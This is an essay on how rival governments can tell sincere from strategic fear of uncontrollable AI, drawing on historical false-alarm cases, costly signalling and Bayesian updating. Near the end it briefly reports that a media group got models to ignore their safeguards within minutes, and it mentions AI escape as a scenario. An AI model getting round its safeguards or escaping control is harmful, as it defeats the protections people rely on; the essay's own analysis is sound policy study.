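Many Americans were worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. These polls don't show that most Americans fear uncontrollable AI, because respondents may have been concerned about jobs, privacy or cheating at school. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, though the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than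 the Chinese population as a whole.

An American politician can win support by sounding worried about uncontrollable AI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a law that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The bill would give the department a new programme and authority over some of the country's richest companies. The senators would gain credit with worried voters from both parties whether or not it passed.

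A president has more to lose by warning that AI is uncontrollable. AI companies and their suppliers are spending heavily on data centres, and such a warning could frighten investors and slow the economy. The industry can also punish its critics. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Many voters worry about AI, but most of them also care about prices, health care and other issues, while a donor with a fortune in AI companies may care about little except the rules for AI.

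President Trump has mostly played down the danger. He called fears about AI overblown, according to NDTV. Before his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He has also claimed that a "sick conspiracy" against AI pleases only China, which suggests that people who warn about AI are serving a rival. That gives his supporters a reason to ignore the warnings without examining them.

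Trump has also used the language of emergency, but to argue for building AI faster. In January 2025 he declared a national energy emergency, and a few days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would use emergency powers to get power plants for AI approved quickly. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and justified the order partly by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. This fits the pattern Buzan and his colleagues describe, with Trump using the threat of defeat by a rival to justify measures that Congress had declined to pass.

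His administration has become less dismissive over time. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety at first. They began to take it more seriously in spring 2026, after Anthropic briefed them on what its Mythos model could do. Polls don't explain that change well, because the public had been worried for years. The officials had probably learned something that alarmed them, although it mainly concerned a model's skill at hacking.

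In the United States, members of Congress and candidates can gain by warning about AI, while the White House gains mostly by reassuring investors and pointing at China. A foreign government judging an American warning should therefore consider who gave it. A senator who warns of runaway machines in an election year may be responding to polls. If Trump gave the same warning, he would be contradicting himself and angering some of his richest supporters, so it would be much better evidence of real fear in Washington.

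## What do past cases of suspected false alarm between rivals show?

In four well-documented cases between 1898 and 1984, a government warned of a danger and its rivals concluded that it had another motive. The missile gap is not among them because it was mostly a dispute within one country. Historians can now compare some of the rivals' suspicions with archives, memoirs and official inquiries. The rivals were usually right that the government stood to gain, but no one has shown in any of the four cases that its leaders thought the danger was imaginary.

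### The Hague conference of 1899

On 24 August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to halt the growth of armaments. In the circular he sent them, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, the Tsar complained that military spending was "threatening the very roots of public prosperity" and that countries were spending millions on weapons that a single discovery could make worthless the next day. Many people took this as a call for disarmament. Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia wanted only to stop further growth and leave the existing balance of power alone.

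According to Geoffrey Best's 1999 lecture *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, other governments immediately asked what Russia would gain from the proposal. They generally thought that Russia was trying to modernise its industry and found the cost of weapons harder to bear than Germany and Austria-Hungary did. They also suspected that Austria was giving its army new artillery and that Russia didn't want to have to match it. Some influential Americans suspected a connection with their country's recent victory over Spain, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*. *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative* (Nikolaev and Pavlova, 2025) records that Leo Tolstoy thought the proposal hypocritical. A German scholar said that, of faith, hope and charity, he lost the first two when he thought about the conference.

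The suspicion about artillery had some basis. *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age, relays an inside account published that year by the St Petersburg correspondent of London's Daily Telegraph. In this account, Germany and France had finished rearming with better guns by Easter 1898, and Russia and Austria faced the same expense. Russia's war minister, General Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested a deal with Austria in which neither country would buy the guns, since the balance between them would be the same either way.

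Sergei Witte, the finance minister, expected Austria to see through this. He thought its leaders would conclude either that Russia was nearly bankrupt and should be made to spend more, or that it was saving money for some hostile scheme. He believed it would look less suspicious to invite every country to limit its arms, and Muravyov's ministry turned his idea into the circular.

This is close to a confession, but it comes from Witte, a friend of the correspondent. Witte despised Muravyov and had good reason to present himself as the cleverest man in the story. In his version, Austria had not yet started buying guns, which differs from what foreign ministers suspected. The Tsar may also have had a less calculating motive. He had seen a book by Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that modern weapons had made war pointless and unthinkable. Best guesses that the Tsar's motives were mixed.

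Even if Witte's story is entirely true, it doesn't show that the Russian government feigned its concern about the cost of armaments. The Tsar said in public that weapons cost too much, and his finance minister thought so in private. They hid the particular purchase that had prompted the discussion. A government that can't afford an arms race has a sincere reason to want it to stop. The Tsar's talk of lasting peace is harder to believe, since Russia had pressed China into leasing it the harbour of Port Arthur that same spring.

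Twenty-six states met at The Hague in May 1899. They agreed only one thing about armaments, that it would be extremely desirable to restrict military budgets. When the expense of arms drew complaints, the German delegates replied that their country could afford both weapons and welfare. A Dutch delegate presented a Russian proposal to ban new kinds of small arms and said it would insult states' honour to suppose they might break their word. A British general politely expressed some doubt, the senior German delegate repeated the point about honour, and the delegates did not pursue inspection any further.

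Using new archive material, the Russian historian Leonid Istyagin finds that the Russian government gave up its disarmament project at the conference when others resisted, having already made its political and propaganda gains. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, the Tsar opposed arms limits on principle. By then Russia had lost most of its fleet, so a freeze would have kept it weak. A government that wanted limits only when they suited it would have acted this way, but a sincere government might also have stopped proposing a freeze that the other great powers refused to consider.

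The suspicious governments still gained a good deal from attending. They agreed on rules for war on land that remain the basis of the modern law of war, and set up a Permanent Court of Arbitration for disputes between states. They also provided for commissions of inquiry to establish disputed facts. Russia needed one in 1904, when its fleet mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them. Britain and Russia accepted an inquiry, which spared them a serious crisis. Hucker's *British Peace Activism and ‘New’ Diplomacy* describes how peace activists used the conference to press their own agenda on the diplomats. They welcomed the rules and cared little whether the price of artillery had moved the Tsar to call the conference.

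### The atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both warned that atomic weapons threatened the world, and each suspected the other of using the danger to gain an advantage. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. According to an American government paper in a collection published by ICAAD, an advocacy group, only this authority could have researched atomic explosives. Violators would have faced "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working.

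Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy all existing stocks, which only the United States had. The Soviet Union would keep its veto over any system of control.

Each plan would have made the other side take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop trying to build a bomb under Baruch's plan, while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly making its own. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Americans objected that Soviet proposals left out international control.

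Cables between Molotov and Stalin, described in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), show how the Soviet side handled that objection. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking them on this point, and suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin agreed two days later. Moscow thus proposed inspections in response to criticism, and would have had a good chance of blocking any it disliked.

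Stalin had already, in August 1945, ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway concludes that the attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks doesn't mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative.

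American suspicions of the Soviet offer were therefore largely correct. Yet Stalin must have thought atomic weapons were dangerous, or he wouldn't have devoted so much of a ruined country's resources to getting one. He seems to have feared American bombs in particular. He could believe in that danger and still make an offer he didn't intend to carry out.

Several of the Americans behind the plan clearly believed in the danger. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime research, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they thought only international agreements could protect the United States from the arms race that would follow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

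Their thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues left out penalties because they didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Baruch accepted most of the report but insisted on adding penalties.

President Truman was also more guarded than the scientists. In July he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm. The same month, during the talks, American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Molotov had reason to think Washington wanted to keep its advantage, but he would have been wrong to conclude that the American warnings were a pretence.

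On 30 December the commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous American offer could have worked. Gromyko's verdict suggests not, but he was recalling Stalin's intentions after four decades. The cables deal mostly with tactics and don't show how Stalin would have responded to such an offer.

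### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the Earth and ruin harvests. It became famous in 1983, when Western Europeans were arguing about whether to accept new American missiles. The Soviet government wanted to keep the missiles out, so a theory that made nuclear war look suicidal was useful to it.

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, said that the KGB had created the nuclear winter scare. By his account, the KGB ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to write a report that would frighten the Western public and keep NATO from placing Pershing missiles in Western Europe. An FBI white paper repeated this as fact. *Higher education and national security* (2011), a blog post about the white paper, objects that nobody had corroborated the story. The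 Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin’s pipe dream* still describes the nuclear winter theory as part of a KGB disinformation operation, and warns of a Russian campaign to revive the fear in 2025.

The dates don't fit the idea that the KGB invented the nuclear winter theory. NATO decided to deploy the Pershing missiles in December 1979. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and John Birks, an American, published the first calculations of how smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky in 1982. An American team including the astronomer Carl Sagan presented the full theory in Washington at the end of October 1983, and the first Pershing missiles reached West Germany a few weeks later. If the KGB had wanted a scientific scare to stop the missiles, it would have wanted it much earlier.

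Soviet scientists did real research on nuclear winter. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the climate for 400 days after a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Their model was extremely coarse, with two atmospheric layers and about 360 boxes covering the Earth's surface, each 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. Temperatures in the simulation fell far below freezing. Michael MacCracken, an American scientist, got similar results from a similar model. *The “nuclear winter” theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* credits another Soviet scientist, Georgy Golitsyn, with a key role in the research. He had earlier studied dust storms on Mars, as had some of the American researchers.

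The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) called this research "not convincing" and found that the Soviet programme was poorly coordinated with other institutions that could have contributed. It also found that the research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models, which is the best evidence against Tretyakov. If the Soviet scientists took the theory from the Americans, the KGB can't have planted it on the Americans through them.

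The KGB could still have promoted the theory once it existed, and Soviet officials certainly used it. They presented the Soviet results as independent confirmation, although Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had relied on Western assumptions about the smoke. American analysts complained that Soviet scientists added nothing new to the modelling in 1984 and failed to supply the separate data on fires and smoke that others had requested. Western scientists criticised an error in how the Soviet model treated sunlight, but it remained until 1985. But Soviet modellers were quick to run a scenario in which only 100 megatons, all dropped on cities, caused a nuclear winter. That let Soviet spokesmen argue that even the limited war they accused Washington of planning would be catastrophic.

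Officials who cared only about propaganda would have used the research this way, but officials who believed the theory would also have wanted to publicise it, and weak computers and secrecy could explain some of the failings. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said in 2000 that the Russian and American models had been a great stimulus to act against nuclear weapons. He may have remembered his motives as better than they were, and his recollection doesn't show what his predecessors believed in 1983.

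Scientists later repeated the simulations with much better models and still found severe cooling after a large nuclear war, though they disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air. The theory may be broadly right, whatever the KGB did with it. A Western government that dismissed it as a Soviet trick would have ignored a possible danger to its own citizens.

### The war scare of 1983

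The Pershing missiles also led to a more dangerous misunderstanding. In 1983 Soviet leaders and newspapers repeatedly accused the United States of preparing for nuclear war. The new missiles could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, so Moscow had reason both to fear them and to frighten Western Europeans into refusing them.

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some American officials later argued that the exercise was too routine to have alarmed anyone. But in 2013 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, identified at least four features that were new in 1983. According to declassified documents the group has posted, American intelligence saw a high level of Soviet military activity in response, including new deployments of weapons and strike forces.

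American analysts nevertheless mostly doubted that Soviet leaders were afraid. According to a report from 1983 or 1984, quoted in a note by State Department historians (available from the National Security Archive), Moscow did not seem to expect a military confrontation soon, contrary to Soviet propaganda. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate, SNIE 11-10-84, that the talk of war was largely propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements abroad, and did not reflect a real fear of imminent conflict. They relied on more than motive, since Soviet diplomats had shown no fear of an attack in private talks and the analysts hadn't seen the general preparations they would have expected before a war.

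President Reagan was less sure. According to documents posted by the National Security Archive, he wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and said he would like to explore this with them face to face.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the president, re-examined the evidence. Its report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year effort. The board concluded that in 1983 the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", and that the 1984 estimates were much too confident. Part of the evidence, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, was that Soviet forces raised their readiness during the exercise and lowered it afterwards, and that flights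 stopped. The board also gave weight to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who reported on Soviet fears in early 1984.

Gordievsky's account shows how a government can frighten itself. In 1981 the KGB began an operation called RYaN to collect signs that the West was planning a surprise nuclear attack. Gordievsky said that officers in London didn't believe the alarming reports they sent home, but sent them because headquarters had asked for them. If he was right, the reports could have frightened Soviet leaders even though the officers who sent them weren't afraid.

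Historian Simon Miles disputes the board's conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies. He argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer, so it could not have set off a panic. He also finds that Warsaw Pact intelligence services watched the exercise fairly calmly. His work is a good reason to distrust the popular story that frightened Soviet leaders nearly started a nuclear war that week.

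Miles hasn't settled the matter, partly because many of the most important Soviet military and political records are still closed. In 2021 the State Department published a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who was the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. He reported that Soviet air units had been ordered to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Such an order wouldn't prove that anyone in Moscow expected an attack, since a careful general might take precautions whenever a rival practised for nuclear war. On the present evidence, some Soviet officials were probably genuinely worried, but it is doubtful that the leadership was close to panic.

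### How rivals misread each other

People who looked for a motive often stopped once they found one. In several of these cases, however, the government's reason to exaggerate was also a reason to worry. Russia couldn't easily afford new guns, so it wanted to stop the arms race and was also alarmed by it. The Soviet Union wanted to frighten Europeans about the Pershing missiles, but the missiles really did shorten its warning of an attack. Finding such a motive is therefore not evidence against the fear, since the motive may come from the same facts that caused it.

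Another mistake was to treat propaganda and fear as alternatives. The American agencies had good evidence in 1984 that Soviet officials were exploiting talk of war, but those officials could have exploited a real fear as easily as an invented one. Washington could ignore mere propaganda, but if Soviet leaders were also frightened, it had reason to reassure them privately about its exercises, which it could do without giving up the missiles.

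Outsiders also asked what "Russia" or "Moscow" believed, although officials in the same government can disagree. In 1946 Oppenheimer wanted to avoid any sign of mistrust, while Baruch insisted on penalties, and both helped shape the American plan. In 1983 a KGB officer in London could think the talk of a surprise attack was nonsense while his superiors took it seriously. Even a well-placed source may therefore know only what his own office thinks.

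The people who decide policy can also change. Yuri Andropov, who had promoted RYaN as head of the KGB, led the Soviet Union during Able Archer, when he was seriously ill. He died in February 1984, and Konstantin Chernenko had replaced him by the time the American agencies judged in May that Soviet leaders did not fear imminent war. The agencies could have been right about Chernenko's government and still have missed a real fear in Andropov's the previous autumn.

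### Why four cases can't give a rate

These four cases can't show how often governments feign the fears they profess. Even if a reader counts none of them as proven feigning, the practice could be either rare or common. If governments feigned fear in a quarter of all such disputes, a random sample of four would contain no feigned case about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If they did so in half, this would still happen about once in 16 samples.

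The four cases aren't a random sample either. They are well known because people argued about them and enough records survived to keep the argument going. Any such list would leave out governments that feigned fear without being suspected, which makes feigning look rarer than it is. It would also leave out governments whose sincere warnings everyone believed, which makes feigning look more common than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

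Russia or the Soviet Union was also involved every time. Two of the cases happened in the same year and concerned the same missiles, so they are hardly independent. Another historian could reasonably choose other disputes and find more feigned fears. Even among these four, the number depends on how feigning is defined. In 1946, Stalin made an insincere offer about a danger he probably took seriously, so a reader who cared mainly about offers would classify that case differently.

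Bush and Conant feared an atomic arms race even though they worked for the country that was winning it. Their example is enough to show that we can't safely infer that a government is pretending just because it gains from a warning, but it doesn't show how often that inference is wrong.

Nuclear winter is probably the closest of the four cases to loss of control over AI. It would have harmed the country that caused it as well as its enemies, and the evidence for it came from disputed models rather than from anything a spy could photograph. Historians also know less about what the leaders believed at the time than they do in the other three cases.

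## How can strategic alarm be told apart from sincere belief?

A government that would gain from alarm has a reason to sound alarmed whether or not it is. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), analysed the same problem in disputes that can lead to war. Rival governments could avoid a war that neither wants by telling each other truthfully what they would fight for. But each also wants a better deal, so it has what Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent.

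In Fearon's simple model of diplomacy, one state decides how much territory to seize after its neighbour announces what it considers worth fighting over. If the seizing state took less whenever the neighbour sounded determined, the neighbour would always sound determined, whatever it meant to do. The seizing state would therefore learn nothing from the announcement and take the same amount whatever it heard. Similarly, if a leading state accepted limits on AI whenever its rival sounded frightened, any rival that wanted those limits would sound frightened.

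Ignoring such statements is risky, because some of them are true. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, this had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russians meant the warning, and within two weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

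### What makes an act convincing

Suppose a government asks its rival to sign an agreement limiting dangerous AI work. Using invented numbers, say the agreement is worth 10 to the government if it sincerely fears loss of control, but only 4, perhaps as a diplomatic success, if it is feigning fear. Without an agreement, the government gets nothing. The rival can't tell whether the fear is sincere, and it will sign only if the government first does something to prove that it is.

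| What the rival asks for | What a sincere government gains overall | What an insincere government gains overall | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that costs nothing | 10 | 4 | Both |
| A safety laboratory that costs 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Only the sincere government |
| The same laboratory, if the agreement is worth 8 to an insincere government | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Both |
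| A verified limit on its own progress, which costs a sincere government 6 and an insincere one 9, if the agreement is again worth 8 to the insincere one | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 9 = −1 | Only the sincere government |

The laboratory is convincing at first because only a government that valued the agreement highly would pay for it. It stops being convincing if an insincere government has more to gain, such as a chance to catch up while its rival obeys. If the agreement is worth 10 to a sincere government and 8 to an insincere one, the rival could ask for something that costs 9, which only the sincere government would gain by accepting. But if the agreement were worth 12 to an insincere government, any cost high enough to deter it would deter a sincere one too.

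A verified limit is a better test of sincerity because an insincere government gives up more by accepting it. Any government that accepts the limit loses some useful research, but a sincere one believes it is also removing a danger from its own laboratories. An insincere one sees no such benefit, and inspections would stop it from cheating if it had planned to. A large sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it would be greater for a government that was pretending.

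An honest government may be able to convince others of its sincerity without losing anything. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal only has to harm a hypothetical dishonest government that might also send it. A breath test works this way, since a sober driver loses nothing by taking it.

Even a good test of this kind is better at showing how much a government values an agreement than why. A government that valued the agreement at 10 only because the AI race was ruining its budget would build the laboratory as readily as a frightened government would.

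### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this scheme to AI. They ask how a United States about to gain overwhelming power from AI could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use that power to threaten their survival. They model a leading state that wants to signal restraint, so their conclusions apply only partly to a government that professes fear.

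A government ties its hands when it makes breaking its word more damaging to itself later. It usually does this by making a public promise that voters or allies would punish it for breaking. An honest government loses nothing by this, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough to back a promise of restraint, because American voters may not mind if their president breaks a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for broken assurances than for empty threats, or didn't punish them at all. A promise to limit dangerous AI might be harder for a leader to break, since it protects the voters too, but only if they also fear the AI.

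A government pays sunk costs at once and can't recover them, whatever it does later. Instalment costs are also unavoidable, but they fall due in the future. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as instalments. An AI safety institute also combines the two, although a government can easily stop paying some of the instalments.

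Reducible costs are those a government pays now but can recover, at least in part, by later doing what it said it would. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which cost money immediately but reduce the harm from a war if the state later fights one. Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow for promises of restraint. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. A government that said it feared uncontrollable AI could make a similar deposit to back a promise to stop the most dangerous work. The amount would be hard to set, because chips worth a fortune today might matter little to a country that had pulled far ahead by cheating.

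The bomb shelters also suggest a way to look for sincere fear. A government that expected an AI system to escape might install manual controls in its power stations or rehearse disconnecting its data centres. The parallel isn't exact, because the value of these preparations depends on whether an accident happens, not on whether the government keeps a promise. But a government feigning fear to impress foreigners would have little reason to prepare quietly. Quek quotes Carl Spaatz, an American air force chief, who thought Soviet shelters for civilians could be among the most significant indicators of Moscow's intentions.

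Patell and Guest find that sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint. In their model, an aggressive United States gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because trust protects it from attack until it can dominate everyone else. It would therefore accept any unavoidable cost that a restrained United States would. Tied hands and escrow can work in principle, because they change what the state will want to do later. But the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint must exceed the gain from breaking it, and that gain could be enormous.

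When a government professes fear, the best signal for its rival to ask for depends on the motive the rival suspects. A government that warns of runaway AI mainly to host summits has fairly little to gain, so even a modest sunk cost might deter it. A government that expects to overtake its rival by cheating could gain so much that no required spending on laboratories would deter it, so the rival would do better to demand inspections or a deposit.

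Signals also go out of date. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem: a burden that seems heavy now may seem light once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. Another is what they call the type shift problem: leaders change their aims or lose office, so even a rival that believes the current president is completely sincere has to consider the next one.

In December 2017, Quek ran experiments on how 1,707 American adults reacted to the four kinds of signal. Each participant read that one country had threatened to go to war with another over a piece of territory. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and participants rated how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were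 low. The experiments show what ordinary Americans find convincing about a threat of war. They are much weaker evidence of what officials would find convincing about AI, and they don't show what should convince officials.

### What each motive predicts

A rival can ask for a costly signal, but most observers can only look at what a government has already done and compare it with what each motive would lead it to do. The table describes pure cases, and a government with mixed motives would fit more than one row.

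| Motive | Who is to bear the limits | If the lead changes hands | If the rival offers what the government asked for | What officials say to each other | Laboratories at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Every state with dangerous models, including its own | It keeps its position | It accepts, or bargains over details | Much the same as in public | It restricts them, at least if rivals restrict theirs |
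| Slowing a rival | Mainly the leading state | It loses interest once it is ahead | It accepts the limits but resists checks | They talk about catching up | It lets them carry on, openly or in secret |
| Keeping a lead | Mainly the states behind | It turns against limits that now hold it back | It finds another reason to keep its restrictions | They talk about staying ahead | It exempts them |
| Standing abroad | Other countries, or nobody | It keeps its position while the attention lasts | It celebrates the agreement and neglects the follow-up | They talk about influence and prestige | It leaves them alone unless a law would win praise |
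| Gain at home | Whoever the government wants to control | It hardly reacts, since its audience is domestic | It keeps its new powers anyway | They put the danger lower than in public | It restricts them where this adds to its powers |

None of these tests separates belief from all the other motives. For example, a ministry that wanted more authority would also be willing to restrict its own country's laboratories, so strict rules at home don't rule out that motive. An observer who suspected it would need to check whether the rules reduce the danger or only give the ministry access to more data.

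Proposals are public, so it is usually easy to see whom they would restrict. An observer can also check, as judges do in trade disputes, whether a government treats the same risk equally strictly at home and abroad. But one policy often serves several purposes. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, accepts that frontier models pose real risks but complains that the vocabulary of AI safety now gives export controls "a respectable name". Dong writes that when the same words also justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell one purpose from the other.

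Yoder describes a similar problem between rivals in general. A government that wants to seem friendly will blame its unfriendly acts on whichever issue the other side cares about least. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany reassured the Allies by claiming that its aggression was meant only to unite ethnic Germans.

A change in which country leads in AI is a better test, because it changes a government's interests but not the danger. This test matters most for a state that is catching up. Yoder explains that a rising state with hostile aims often cooperates while it is weak, because opposition could then stop its rise. Its caution about AI might disappear once it no longer needed its rival's goodwill.

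Such changes are rare, but an observer may not have to wait for one, because a state can lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. If it wants limits only where it trails, its interests probably explain its position better than fear does.

A government may also change its rules because its position has changed, even if its view of the danger has not. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. Stricter or looser rules would then reflect how confident the government is, and would be weak evidence of how much it fears AI. It would be more suspicious if a government stopped warning of the danger as soon as the warning stopped being useful.

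A rival can test whether a government's alarm is sincere by offering what the government asked for. Game theorists call this screening, and it works when sincere and insincere governments are likely to respond differently. The offer should contain as little as possible beyond the request. Amodei's proposal to slow down came with chip restrictions, which made China's response hard to interpret. An offer should also include checks to deter a government that hopes to cheat.

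Private statements are valuable, but it matters who hears them. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2019) examined more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. It found that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any diplomatic message did, and that private messages were a more precise channel than public ones. The findings don't show whether those perceptions were accurate.

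A government can also mislead a rival in private. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. A government that is really afraid may also hide its fear from foreigners, which is one reason the 1983 war scare is still hard to judge. Conversations among a government's own officials are better evidence, because they have less reason to pretend to each other. Spies sometimes get hold of these conversations quickly, but historians usually have to wait decades for them.

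### Putting numbers on the evidence

In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little asks why anyone would listen to a speaker who obviously wants to change their mind. Little's first answer is that some messages are easier to send when the facts support them. Listeners can use probability theory to work out how much weight to give such a message.

If 40 of 100 governments that might be feigning fear of uncontrollable AI were sincere, an observer who knew only this would put the chance that any one of them was sincere at 40%. These figures and the ones that follow are invented to show the method.

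Suppose that 40 of 100 governments are sincere, and that 90% of the sincere governments and 80% of the insincere ones warn of the danger in public. Then 36 sincere governments and 48 insincere ones give the warning, so 43% of those that give it are sincere. The warning raises an observer's estimate that a government is sincere only from 40% to 43%, because both kinds are likely to give it.

Suppose a rival offers each of the 100 governments an agreement that places verified limits on the rival's own progress. If 60% of the 40 sincere governments and 10% of the 60 insincere ones accept, that makes 24 sincere and 6 insincere governments. A government that accepts therefore has an 80% chance of being sincere.

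Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance. Sixteen of the sincere governments refuse, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets, and 54 of the insincere ones also refuse, so a government that refuses still has a 23% chance of being sincere.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the chance that a government is sincere divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (share of sincere governments that would do this ÷ share of insincere governments that would do it)

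The odds that the government is sincere start at 40 to 60, or two-thirds. A warning multiplies them by 90/80, or about 1.1. Accepting verified limits multiplies them by 60/10, or six, and refusing multiplies them by 40/90, or a little less than half.

The rule is easy to misuse when a government repeats itself. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements, including Xi's warning of July 2026. It was published by MIRI, a research group that campaigns for international limits on AI. If ten warnings were independent, multiplying the odds by 90/80 ten times would raise the estimate from 40% to 68%. But once a government has a position, its officials usually repeat it, so the tenth warning adds very little to the first. A warning from before the government had anything to gain would be stronger evidence than several recent ones.

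Observers who agree about all these shares can still disagree about a particular government because they started with different opinions. If the government accepted verified limits, someone who had put the chance that it was sincere at 10% would raise this to 40%, while someone who had started at 70% would rise to 93%. Both would have followed the rule correctly, and it would take further evidence to bring their estimates closer together.

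The shares are guesses, and the estimate can change a good deal if they are wrong. If inspections were so weak that 40% of insincere governments would accept them, acceptance would raise the estimate only to 50%. An observer should therefore spend more time studying how hard the checks would be to cheat than what the government says when it signs.

### What can mislead an observer

A government may fail to restrict its laboratories because it doesn't know how. It may lack engineers who can test advanced models, or have written rules that nobody can enforce. China Media Project, which is sceptical of Beijing's sincerity, asks why China is so concerned with regulating AI yet has fallen behind on the basic safety problem of users tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. Its own attempt to do this took five minutes, while Britain's AI Security Institute needed up to seven hours to break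 some of the anonymous models it tested.

Poor safeguards are weak evidence that a government is feigning fear, however. China Media Project also cites the British institute's view that open-source models are especially hard to protect against misuse, and many leading Chinese models are open. A government could sincerely fear misuse but still prefer open models for their commercial benefits, or be unable to make them safe.

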